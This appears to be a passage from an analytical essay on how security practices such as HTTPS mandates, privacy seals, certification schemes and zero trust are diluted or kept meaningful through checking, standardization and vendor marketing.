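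18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) reports that the share of main executive-branch domains using HTTPS rose from about 30 to about 75 per cent in 18 months, and the share using HSTS rose from 2 to 43 per cent. The figures were lower when 18F included some 26,000 subdomains, and no complete list of subdomains existed. Many agencies missed the deadline, and outsiders could identify them. GCN (2017), a trade publication, found that 31 per cent of about 1,200 monitored domains had not finished converting, and that the Postal Service had HTTPS on one of its six domains. Government Technology's *More than 300 federal .gov websites fail to meet domain encryption deadline* named the Census Bureau and the Food and Drug Administration among the agencies that were late.

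HTTPS was spreading everywhere in those years, so some of the rise would have happened without a rule. 18F compared the federal figures with an October 2016 scan of the million most popular websites, which found that about 33 per cent supported HTTPS and 3 per cent used HSTS. Even from zero in mid-2015, those sites would have gained only 33 and 3 percentage points, compared with federal gains of about 45 and 41. Federal adoption also jumped in December 2016, just before the deadline. The comparison is imperfect because large companies would be a closer match for federal agencies than popular websites in general. 18F was also judging a programme that its parent agency helped to run. EFF, a digital rights group, also credited much of the progress to the rule, though it relied partly on 18F's figures.

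OMB's 2022 strategy raised the minimum again by requiring agencies to encrypt web traffic inside their own networks, which the 2015 rule had only encouraged. However, 18F counted encrypted sites and did not measure how many interceptions encryption prevented. The 2015 rule was also modest but specific, since an agency could pass the scan only by serving its pages over HTTPS. It is therefore better evidence for setting a low requirement than for letting a demanding term become vague.

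### Crowding out and false confidence

A weak version does harm if organisations adopt it in place of a strong one, or if they relax because they have it. Suppose the weak version in the invented example cuts risk by 8 per cent. If the 50 strict adopters keep their full version while 550 others take the weak one, they prevent 7.4 breaches a year in total. If the 50 also switch to the weak version, because it earns the same label for less money, the total falls to 4.8. Now suppose a fifth of the 600 weak adopters feel safe enough to neglect other defences, and their risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent. The net gain falls to about 1.4 breaches, less than the 50 strict adopters would have prevented alone.

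Both dangers have parallels outside computing. BankTrack, a campaign group, complained that Equator banks claimed to follow the gold standard while financing tar sands and coal-fired power plants. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, argues that staff can disengage when managers keep repeating a flattering message that does not match the work. A security engineer who hears that the company has zero trust, but knows that the payroll server is still open to the whole office, might well stop raising the problem.

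Defenders of dilution reply that the weak version is a stage, which can be tightened once many organisations have committed to it. Haack and colleagues suggest that stricter entry rules might have confined the Equator Principles to a small group of banks. *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* (Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn, 2021) proposes a sequence in which organisations first adopt a practice in name, while nobody looks closely, and a later shift to transparency pushes them to carry it out. In the model, this works best when, among other conditions, the practice is difficult to abandon.

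Banks have since shown why that condition matters. By March 2024, four of the biggest US banks had left the Equator Principles, though all four said the principles would continue to inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*). They left after changes to the group's governance and signatory rules, and during Republican pressure on such commitments (Devex, *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*). The stricter terms may therefore not have been the cause. In 2022, several US banks reportedly considered leaving the Net Zero Banking Alliance, a climate group, over tougher enforcement. The alliance then said it would impose no additional requirements, but six large US banks eventually left (GTR, *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*).

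The government can tighten its zero trust requirements for as long as it keeps the policy, because federal agencies cannot opt out of a presidential order. A private company that finds the stricter version too expensive can stop using the phrase "zero trust".

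## The view that the method of checking decides

Grievance procedures and the HTTPS rule were both modest requirements, but compliance with the HTTPS rule was easier to check. Anyone with a computer could test a federal website, while judges often accepted an employer's grievance policy without examining whether it worked. Economists and security engineers who study certification would expect this difference to matter, because they think a label is only as reliable as the checking behind it.

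This view assumes that most organisations look for the easiest way to satisfy whoever checks them. They will sign a policy if that is enough to pass, and do the work if nothing else will pass. If that is right, the same phrase can describe real practice under one scheme and nothing under another, and the sincerity of the adopter and the strictness of the doctrine matter much less than Meyer and Rowan, or the defenders of dilution, suppose.

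### The market for lemons

The economic theory behind this view comes from Akerlof's (1970) paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, meaning a bad car, but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. The lemons pull that price down, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality further. Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize with two other economists, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credited the three with transforming how economists think about markets.

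Security has the same problem. As an invented example, suppose hospitals want to buy a payroll service. A well-defended service is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs $80,000 to provide, while a badly defended one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. Half the sellers are of each kind. The hospitals know this but cannot tell which seller is which, so they will pay at most the average value of $70,000. At that price a good seller loses $10,000 on every contract and must leave the market or cut its defences. Once the hospitals realise that only bad services are left, the price falls to $40,000 or less. A hospital and a good seller would both gain from a contract at $90,000, but they never sign one. Good sellers survive only if they make up at least two-thirds of the market, because the average value then covers their costs.

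Akerlof's own example ends with no market. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50 per cent more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 offer them for sale. The average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price.

Akerlof also observes that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A software company that spends heavily on security pays the full bill itself and slightly improves the reputation of all software companies. Remedies for this problem include guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees are hard to write for security because a breach may have several causes, and customers who never discover an intruder will not punish the brand, so the remaining option is some form of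 certificate.

### When a certificate tells buyers something

A certificate helps the hospitals tell good sellers from bad only if it costs bad sellers more to obtain. Suppose a certified service sells for $100,000 and an uncertified one for $40,000. A bad seller who gets the certificate without improving anything takes in an extra $60,000, so it will apply unless the certificate costs more than that. A good seller has a margin of $20,000, so it will apply only if the certificate costs less than that. If anyone can get the certificate for $5,000 by filling in a questionnaire, everyone will, and the hospitals will be back to paying the average.

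A real test creates the difference in cost because a bad seller must repair its service to pass. With a fee of $5,000, a bad seller that spends another $50,000 a year on defences earns $15,000 from a certified contract, compared with $10,000 from an uncertified one, so it makes the repairs. In this example, the check changes what sellers do as well as sorting them.

Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, expresses the condition as a probability. (Benjamin Edelman, who was then at Harvard Business School, is a different scholar from Lauren Edelman.) Let *t* mean that a website is trustworthy and *s* that it displays a seal. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief on new evidence, is

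P(t | s) = P(s | t) × P(t) / P(s)

The seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In symbols, P(t | s) is greater than P(t) exactly when P(s | t) is greater than P(s | not t), where t means that the site is trustworthy and s means that it has the seal.

### Privacy seals

Edelman tested this condition on TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Data on how the sites behaved came from SiteAdvisor, and the paper discloses that Edelman sat on that company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them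 on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. The comparison covers about half a million of the most popular sites and includes BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor to TRUSTe.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal, so seeing the seal should have made visitors more suspicious. One holder, Direct Revenue, made advertising software disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal. A tester who entered a single email address at another, Maxmoolah, then received 485 emails a week.

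TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Its income came from the sites it certified, which paid up to $7,999 a year, so turning an applicant away cost it money. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both accounts may be true, since a company can rewrite its privacy policy and still send spam.

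Sites with forms and downloads can fail automated tests in more ways than simpler sites can, and they may also be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis on those sites alone, and TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse. A stronger objection is that TRUSTe had never promised what SiteAdvisor tested. Its rules did not restrict how many emails a site could send or what its software did, so some of the 50 sites may have obeyed every rule. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He is probably right, but his answer moves part of the blame from lax checking to the choice of what to check.

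BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaint record. Its members look better than average, but with only three bad sites among them, the difference is not statistically significant. The stricter checks also slowed the scheme. BBBOnLine built up a backlog, issued only 631 privacy certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

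If buyers learned quickly, the lax seal should have disappeared instead. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly and others never do, so a certifier can rely for years on the reputation of its first members. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

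### The chemical industry's promise

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main American trade group, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry was also falling, from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Every CMA member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the CMA a report signed by the chief executive. One CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA required no outside check and had never expelled a member for falling short.

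King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the programme with other chemical companies. They could do this because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions regardless of membership. The data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate.

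Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The second finding is weaker, because the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They advise caution about concluding that the programme did harm, but they found no sign in any version of the analysis that it had helped.

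King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A poor performer can hide behind a shared badge, and a member that feels safe from criticism has less reason to make an effort. The first part of this explanation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Companies became participants in 1990 because they already belonged to the trade association, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join it later. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The slow improvement is better evidence that checking matters, because more than 100 required practices and an annual report had no visible effect on the plants' emissions.

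King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators. The scholar Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It has twice given the government regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, so the threat of shutdown may not explain the whole difference. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what its members are doing. By 2002 the chemical industry had moved in that direction, with a mandatory security programme that included third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

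### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence from the seals and Responsible Care is limited because companies chose whether to take part. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem. A court had ordered industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, in addition to the state regulator's own checks. Nobody involved, including the plants and the auditors, thought the system was working. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the regulator to try another system on randomly chosen plants. 3ie, the non-profit organisation that supported the trial, describes it as the first randomised controlled trial of an environmental regulation.

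The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 continued to choose their own auditors, negotiate the fees and pay them directly, and nobody verified the reports. The other 233 got an auditor by random assignment. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* gives the auditor's fee as a fixed 45,000 rupees, paid from a common pool. Independent agencies repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

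After a year the researchers had the measurements repeated at plants in both groups. They compared the new readings with the auditors' reports to measure honesty directly, which is seldom possible with audits. Auditors under the old system had systematically reported less pollution than there was. Under the new system, false reports that a plant complied with the limits fell by 80 per cent, according to 3ie. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions. They had received no new equipment and faced no new limits, so the most likely reason is that they could no longer count on a clean report to protect them from the regulator.

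This is the best evidence for the view, because random assignment rules out the possibility that better plants chose better auditors. But the trial changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee, the re-testing and later the pay for accuracy together, so it cannot show which mattered most. The state's regulator could also punish polluters, and an honest report might achieve less where nobody can act on it. The trial convinced the regulator to adopt random assignment, set fees and re-checking for its whole audit scheme in January 2015.

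### Laboratories that the vendor pays

Security certification has moved in the opposite direction, from checkers the government employed to checkers the seller hires. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace the change from a 1970 report by a Pentagon task force under Willis Ware, which recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a computer system should test it. The National Security Agency (NSA) later did this for systems that handled classified information, using criteria known as the Orange Book. Two newer standards, Common Criteria for many kinds of security product and FIPS 140 for devices and software that encrypt data, also cover commercial products. Under both, the maker chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to test the product.

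A maker prefers a laboratory that asks few questions and finishes quickly. As a safeguard, a government body grants the certificate based on the laboratory's report, and it can withdraw the licence of a laboratory with poor standards. But Murdoch and colleagues know of no laboratory that has lost its licence. Laboratories with high standards reported losing business because of those standards.

Their main example is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type the PIN for a bank card. The relevant standard required such terminals to resist devices that record the PIN. A criminal could defeat this one by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried card details and PINs unencrypted. When the researchers asked which laboratory had approved it, nobody would tell them or release the report. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had evaluated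 the terminal but no government body had certified it. The British banks' association called such products "Common Criteria evaluated", and some vendors then described them as certified. These individual failures show that a certified or "evaluated" product can be easy to break, but not how often this happens or whether laboratories chosen by someone other than the vendor would do better.

### What the designers of a scheme have to settle

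The cases differ on who picks the checker, who pays the checker, whether anyone re-tests the results, what the penalty is for failing, and whether the test covers something that matters. Anyone proposing audits of AI developers has to settle the same points. The table compares four schemes on them.

| | TRUSTe | Responsible Care before outside verification | Gujarat, new system | Common Criteria |
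|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker | The website | The company assesses itself | Random assignment | The product's maker |
| Who pays | The website | The company | A common pool | The product's maker |
| Re-testing | Little, mostly after complaints | None | A random sample | A government body reviews the laboratory's report |
| Cost of failure | Two certificates revoked in ten years | No expulsions | Exposure to the regulator | No certificate for the maker; no known loss of a laboratory's licence |
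| What the check covers | Privacy policies and stated practices | Management practices | Measured pollution | The design of the product |

People who agree that checking matters still disagree about how it should be done. A government that employs its own testers removes the conflict of interest, but Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to hand the work to a market of laboratories. A careful checker may also handle too few applicants to matter, as BBBOnLine shows. King and Lenox want outsiders to do the checking because there are legal and practical limits on what a trade association can enforce. But an outsider without access to a company's records may see less than a colleague from the industry, and the nuclear institute, an insider, seems to have worked because a regulator backed it.

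Penalties usually fall on the organisation that fails the check, but incentives can also target the checker. The Gujarat trial rewarded auditors for being right, and Edelman proposes making a certifier liable for its worst mistakes if it has not taken reasonable care. TRUSTe earned a fee whenever it issued a certificate, even wrongly, and so had no financial reason to refuse one. Liability would change that incentive but also raise the price of certificates. A cheaper measure is to publish complaints, so that outsiders can see whether the certifier acted on them.

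### Independent checks of the wrong thing

A checker can be honest, independent and well paid and still measure something that has little to do with safety. The Orange Book is a difficult case for anyone who blames the market in laboratories, because the NSA did the evaluations itself. Yet a panellist at a US National Academies discussion of software certification recalled that when systems were approved at C2, one of the Orange Book's grades, "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

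The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to guard their encryption keys, earned the highest level of FIPS 140 after a stringent evaluation of its defences against tampering, which included layers of mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The evaluation did not cover the software that enforced the banks' rule, which was that no single employee should be able to extract the most sensitive keys. That software still produced 56-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility, a search that took two days in 2001. The attacker could then join two of these keys into a 112-bit key, which the device would accept as strong and use to encrypt other keys for export. Knowing both halves, the attacker could decrypt the exported keys without physically tampering with the device.

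Better checking can make this kind of label more harmful. In the payroll example, a hospital that distrusts a certificate pays $40,000 for a bad service, which is what the service is worth. If an auditor known to be honest confirms that every certified seller has a written access policy, and the hospital takes this to mean good security, it pays $100,000 for the same service and loses $60,000. Murdoch and colleagues describe a similar problem in banking, where banks cited certification as evidence against customers who disputed a withdrawal, often without disclosing the report that would have shown the certification's limits.

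The auditors in Gujarat used instruments at the plant to measure the harm directly. Security has no equivalent measurement. An auditor can count controls, but the count doesn't show whether they reduce breaches, a question Daniel Woods and Sebastian Seymour examine in a review of the available studies. Trying to break into the payroll server from a marketing employee's computer comes closer to a direct measurement, although it tests only the routes that the tester thinks of.

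Supporters of the view reply that choosing the right measure is part of designing the check. This is fair, but it lets them explain any failure afterwards by finding a fault in the method. To avoid that, they would have to name the features of a good check in advance and count it against the view if a scheme had all of them and practice stayed the same. They would also have to explain improvement where checking was weak. The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in the decade that King and Lenox studied, and Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the main causes were public pressure and greater efficiency. The role of public pressure can still fit the view, because the emissions reports gave the public something to check, even though the industry's own programme did not.

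## Did the meaning of zero trust survive standardization and sale?

Auditors can't check whether an organisation practises zero trust until someone decides what the phrase requires. NIST did so in the 2020 reference document. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian federal networks, published a graded scale, and the Defense Department drew up a list of activities. NIST and CISA both kept Kindervag's central claim that a place on the network is no basis for trust. They were less strict about how much an organisation has to do, and how soon. Security vendors could therefore quote an official text without showing that their customers had reached any particular level.

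### NIST's seven tenets

Federal agencies began the work of standardizing zero trust. Kerman, who led the project at NIST, writes that 21 representatives of civilian and defence agencies met in October 2018 to agree on definitions. NIST and the council of federal chief information officers started the project in February 2019. Rose and colleagues released public drafts in September 2019 and February 2020, and the final version in August 2020.

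Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts and ideas for deciding accurately on each request, granting the least privilege necessary, on a network "viewed as compromised". They then list seven tenets, which in plain words are:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, whatever network it crosses. A request from inside the office has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
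3. The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. A changeable policy decides who gets access. It takes account of the user, the application and the state of the device, and may also consider behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the security of all the devices and other assets it owns or works with.
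6. It strictly checks identity and permission before allowing access, and keeps reassessing them afterwards.
7. It collects as much information as possible about its assets, network and communications, and uses this to improve security.

An organisation that did all of this would handle the payroll clerk's request much as Google would. But Rose and colleagues call the tenets "the ideal goal" and accept that an organisation may not fully implement all of them. The wording also leaves room for choice. The definition refers to decisions per request, but the third tenet covers access per session, and the check on the requester may have happened "sometime recently". Under the sixth tenet, users need a second proof of identity for "some or all" resources. Each organisation's policy sets how often the system repeats its checks, and must balance security against convenience and cost.

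Rose and colleagues describe three approaches to building such a system. In enhanced identity governance, anyone may join the network, but the payroll server opens only to users with the right identity and privileges. Rose and colleagues note a drawback: an intruder on the network can still explore it or flood it with traffic. In micro-segmentation, the organisation puts the payroll server, or a small group of related servers, on its own section of the network behind a gateway. The third approach, often called a "software-defined perimeter", uses the network itself. A controller connects the clerk's laptop to the server only after the decision point has approved the connection. Rose and colleagues say a full solution has elements of all three approaches, although an organisation may use one as its main source of policy.

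How far an intruder can get depends partly on where the organisation puts the gateway. Ideally it sits directly in front of the payroll server. But some old databases cannot communicate with a gateway, so Rose and colleagues also describe an "enclave" model, in which one gateway sits at the boundary of a whole data centre. They acknowledge that this model may not protect each resource individually and may let users see resources they have no right to open. If an agency kept all its servers in that data centre, it would have a new perimeter, smaller and better guarded than the old one, but there would still be considerable trust inside it.

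The agency could also take as long as it liked. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter security "for an indefinite period", and they advise moving one business process at a time, perhaps starting with a low-risk one. This gradual approach makes sense, because a system that lacks information about users and devices will refuse legitimate requests and stop people from working. But an agency that has moved only its purchasing system is still following NIST's advice.

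### What NIST kept, loosened and added

The table compares NIST's text with what Kindervag proposed in 2010 and what Google built.

| Subject | Kindervag or Google | NIST, 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No trust for being inside the network (both) | The same | Kept |
| Privilege | Only what the job requires, strictly enforced (Kindervag) | The least that the task needs | Kept |
| Frequency of checks | Every request (Google) | Every session, then as local policy requires | Loosened |
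| Inspection | All traffic, internal and external (Kindervag) | As much information as possible | Loosened |
| Devices | Company-managed machines for the finance application (Google) | Personal devices may reach some resources | Loosened |
| Exceptions | An owner and an expiry date for each (Google) | A mixed system for an indefinite period | Loosened |
| Internal applications | Moved onto the public internet (Google) | Not among the tenets | Dropped |
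| Common vocabulary | Little | Decision points, enforcement points and models for arranging them | Added |

Some of the loosening was probably unavoidable. Kindervag wanted organisations to inspect all traffic, while NIST's second tenet calls for protecting all communication, usually by encrypting it. Encrypted traffic can't easily be inspected, so security staff have to rely instead on machine learning and on information about the traffic, such as its source and volume, as a history of zero trust in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, explains. Google could also insist on rules that would be hard to impose on a hospital whose contractors and visiting doctors bring their own computers.

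NIST's version of zero trust has high fidelity to the original, in Ansari and colleagues' terms, but NIST left its extensiveness, or how far an organisation carries it out, almost entirely to the adopter. The tenets appear to preserve the doctrine intact, but the advice on migration is so loose that almost anything an organisation does might count as adopting it.

### CISA's scale and the unchanged network

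A maturity model is supposed to grade how far an organisation has adopted zero trust. CISA published the first version of its model in 2021 as a draft for comment. It had three stages, Traditional, Advanced and Optimal, and CISA called it a "stopgap solution" to help agencies plan, according to GovWin IQ's *CISA’s Zero Trust Maturity Model Seeks to Optimize Federal Cybersecurity*.

The second version of CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) divides security into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Visibility, automation and governance are capabilities that apply across all five. The second version also adds a stage called Initial between Traditional and Advanced because, according to a CISA press release, organisations begin from different starting points. The new stage lets an agency show progress earlier, which may encourage it to continue,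 but it also lets the agency report a first advance after doing less.

CISA restored one of Google's demands that NIST had left out. Under "Accessible Applications", an agency advances by making some, then most, then all suitable important applications available to authorised users over the public internet. An agency can hardly do this safely while it relies on its internal network for protection. The top stage, Optimal, is also stricter than NIST's tenets in places. An agency at this stage continuously validates identity with a method that resists phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details), and divides its network into many small, separately guarded sections.

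Other additions have less to do with the original doctrine. The model's grading criteria include off-site backups, network resilience and how agencies write and release software. These are sensible practices, but Kindervag's three rules did not cover them, and an agency can improve its backups without changing what an intruder can reach. CISA leaves the specifics of logging and monitoring outside the model and refers agencies to other federal guidance, although logging all traffic was one of the three rules.

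CISA lets each pillar advance at its own pace until the pillars need to work together. Suppose an agency has bought a new login system and begun to organise its devices and data, but has left its network unchanged. The stages in the table come from CISA's descriptions.

| Pillar | What the agency does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Requires a password and a code from a phone, and checks the user's location | Initial |
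| Devices | Receives reports that laptops send about themselves, and uses some of them to approve access | Initial |
| Networks | Runs one large network with few limits on what its machines can reach | Traditional |
| Applications | Has begun to consider identity and device before opening some applications | Initial |
| Data | Has begun to automate its inventory and its access controls | Initial |

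The agency can truthfully report that it has passed the starting point in four of five pillars. But an intruder who controls a marketing employee's computer can still connect to the payroll server. The new login page may stop someone using a stolen password, but it doesn't help if the server's software has an unpatched flaw that can be exploited from any machine on the network, or an old maintenance account that bypasses the page.

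Even a fifth Initial rating might not protect the payroll server. An agency reaches Initial for network segmentation when it "begins to deploy" a design that isolates critical systems, and it could begin with systems other than payroll. At Advanced, it extends isolation to more of the network. Only the Optimal description clearly covers the whole network.

CISA does call Traditional the starting point, and it describes the model as a general guide rather than "a strict set of requirements". It also expects agencies to assess each pillar, so anyone who reads the whole assessment will see that the network has not changed. That detail is lost when somebody shortens the assessment to a claim that the agency is "on the zero trust maturity model", which is true of almost every organisation. Microsoft, whose guidance matches its cloud services to CISA's stages, assumes that every organisation is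 at least at the Traditional stage.

CISA has not announced a third version of its *Zero Trust Maturity Model* on the model's page, which now carries a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy.

### The Defense Department's list

The Defense Department (DoD) measures zero trust with a checklist that has a pass mark. Its execution roadmap contains 152 activities. A military service or agency reaches the "target" level by completing 91 of them, and the "advanced" level by completing the other 61 as well. The roadmap groups the work into 45 capabilities, 42 of which belong to the target level. DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, describes the target level as the minimum security requirement for the department's unclassified and secret networks, due by the end of fiscal 2027.

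A list this long turns the doctrine into tasks that staff can assign and count. The first activity, for instance, is to make an inventory of users. DoD requires each of its components to draw on an authoritative source of identities, connect it to the process by which people join, move and leave, and identify users with special privileges. Staff may manage identities by hand if necessary, in preparation for automation. Little of this is specific to zero trust, and a component could finish it without changing its network. But the inventory has to come first, because a system cannot check a user it has no record of.

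DoD's list of activities has grown more precise. The first version raised questions about what each activity was meant to achieve, so DoD added an "end state" in a revision that covered the target-level activities and left the advanced ones for later. This is the opposite of dilution, because a written end state makes it harder to claim an activity is complete by pointing to a purchase or a policy document. Whether anyone checks those claims is a separate question, to be taken up with the record of the federal mandates.

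In January 2026, the National Security Agency issued separate step-by-step guidelines for zero trust, according to a blog post, *Inside the Pentagon's $977M Zero Trust Transformation*. SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* reports that the department was also preparing a second version of its strategy, for release around March 2026, that would extend zero trust from office computing to weapons, industrial equipment and other connected devices. DefenseScoop quotes Randy Resnick, the senior adviser in charge of the effort, on keeping the two levels but setting different outcomes for each type of system. The new strategy would greatly widen the scope of a doctrine that Kindervag developed for company networks, but the separate lists of outcomes suggest that the department was not simply applying the old label to new equipment.

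The three official versions therefore loosen the doctrine by different amounts. An organisation can follow NIST's text at almost any speed and can place itself on CISA's scale without doing anything new, but it cannot reach the Defense Department's target without completing a list of 91 activities. Staff may then concentrate on finishing the list and pay too little attention to stopping intruders. Power identified a similar risk in auditing.

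### From a way of thinking to a platform

Vendor capture occurs when sellers control what a term means, so that it comes to fit what they sell. Kindervag had called zero trust a way of thinking, and the DoD strategy likewise states that it is "not a capability or device that may be bought". A CrowdStrike white paper is nevertheless titled "CrowdStrike Provides Target and Advanced DoW Zero Trust Activities" (DoW stands for Department of War, the department's newer name). CrowdStrike's security software may well help with many of these activities, but a component of the department still has to carry them out, including the inventory of its own users.

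KYE Protocol, a smaller vendor, turns zero trust principles into a score. Its page *NIST SP 800-207*, named after the NIST document, divides that document into 40 requirements and reports that the company's product has "94% covered". NIST did not list 40 requirements, and its later guide to building zero trust systems describes zero trust as a set of concepts and principles, "not a set of technical specifications that can be complied with". These vendor pages illustrate how sellers use the term but cannot show how common such claims are.

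Definitions in the professional literature have moved in the same direction. ACM Queue quotes one by Jason Garbis and Jerry Chapman, who call a zero trust system "an integrated security platform" that uses information from many tools to enforce policy across an organisation. The article favours this definition over Kindervag's three rules because most professionals would see the rules as ordinary good practice. The definition is certainly more informative about how the parts work together, but it also describes something a company could sell. NIST lists Garbis among the contributors to its guide from Appgate, a vendor of zero trust products. That doesn't make the definition wrong. Engineers who have built such systems as platforms may define them that way from experience.

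Product categories have narrowed the meaning of the phrase further. "Zero trust network access", or ZTNA, is the usual name for a service that connects a user to particular applications instead of the whole network, and companies often buy it to replace a VPN. For the payroll clerk working at home, it can do most of what NIST's model requires. But if the company applies it only to remote staff, it still trusts its internal network, so people in the office keep their old access and an intruder on an office computer gets the same access.

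### The companies that name the categories

Research companies such as Forrester and its larger rival Gartner influence product categories because buyers consult them before choosing a product. They name a type of product, describe what belongs in it and rank the companies that sell it. Both buyers and sellers pay for their research and advice. Sellers that rank highly have a reason to promote the category, and an analyst who named a successful category has a reason to keep using it.

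Forrester restated its doctrine in 2018 as "Zero Trust eXtended". ACM Queue describes the new version as a way to help organisations acquire technology and add zero trust to old systems. Kindervag's three rules concerned how a network should treat a request. The extended version gives buyers seven headings for sorting products: data, networks, people, workloads, devices, visibility and analytics, and automation and orchestration. It is a better guide to what to look for, but it is less definite about what the finished system must do.

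CISA's model has nearly the same headings as Forrester's. Forrester's first five areas match CISA's five pillars, except that CISA uses "identity" instead of "people" and groups applications with workloads. Forrester's last two areas match two of CISA's three cross-cutting capabilities, and CISA added the third, governance. CISA credits the illustration of its pillars to a 2019 report by the American Council for Technology and Industry Advisory Council, a body that brings together officials and contractors. The resemblance makes it likely that the analysts' categories for the market influenced how the government grades agencies, either directly or through that report. It doesn't show that Forrester or any vendor decided what agencies must do to reach a given stage.

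### NIST builds nineteen systems with vendors

The closest cooperation between government and vendors took place in a NIST laboratory. NIST invited companies to contribute products or expertise through a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It signed research agreements with 24 of them, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, IBM, Cisco, Okta and Zscaler. The partners built the 19 example systems described in NIST's guide of June 2025. Its title pages list 95 people, 78 of them under a vendor's name. NIST also tried to show what each company's products could do when those products had overlapping functions.

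The team worked in phases. The first systems used tools for managing identities and devices that an organisation might already own, and protected only resources on its own premises. The second phase added cloud services and the discovery of unknown devices. The last phase added the other approaches from the 2020 document, such as micro-segmentation. To test the results, the team used software from Mandiant, one of the 24 companies, that imitates an attacker and records how the defences respond.

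The guide shows that a single product is far from a complete system. The first system on NIST's list combined products from nine companies and used digital certificates from a tenth. It could check the user and the user's device, but not the identity or health of the server that held the data. It also could not keep an unapproved machine off the network. The team found that, without custom engineering, many products in this phase could not work together as the design required.

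Some of these problems persisted. In a later system, one company's software could receive reports from Microsoft's that a laptop didn't comply with the rules, but it couldn't pass on problems it detected itself. Systems often had several decision points that didn't share information, so one might have evidence that a user was suspicious while another had data only about the user's device. Policies were spread across these decision points, and the team found it hard to understand the rules as a whole. The payroll check depends on combining such facts, so these gaps affect the substance of zero trust.

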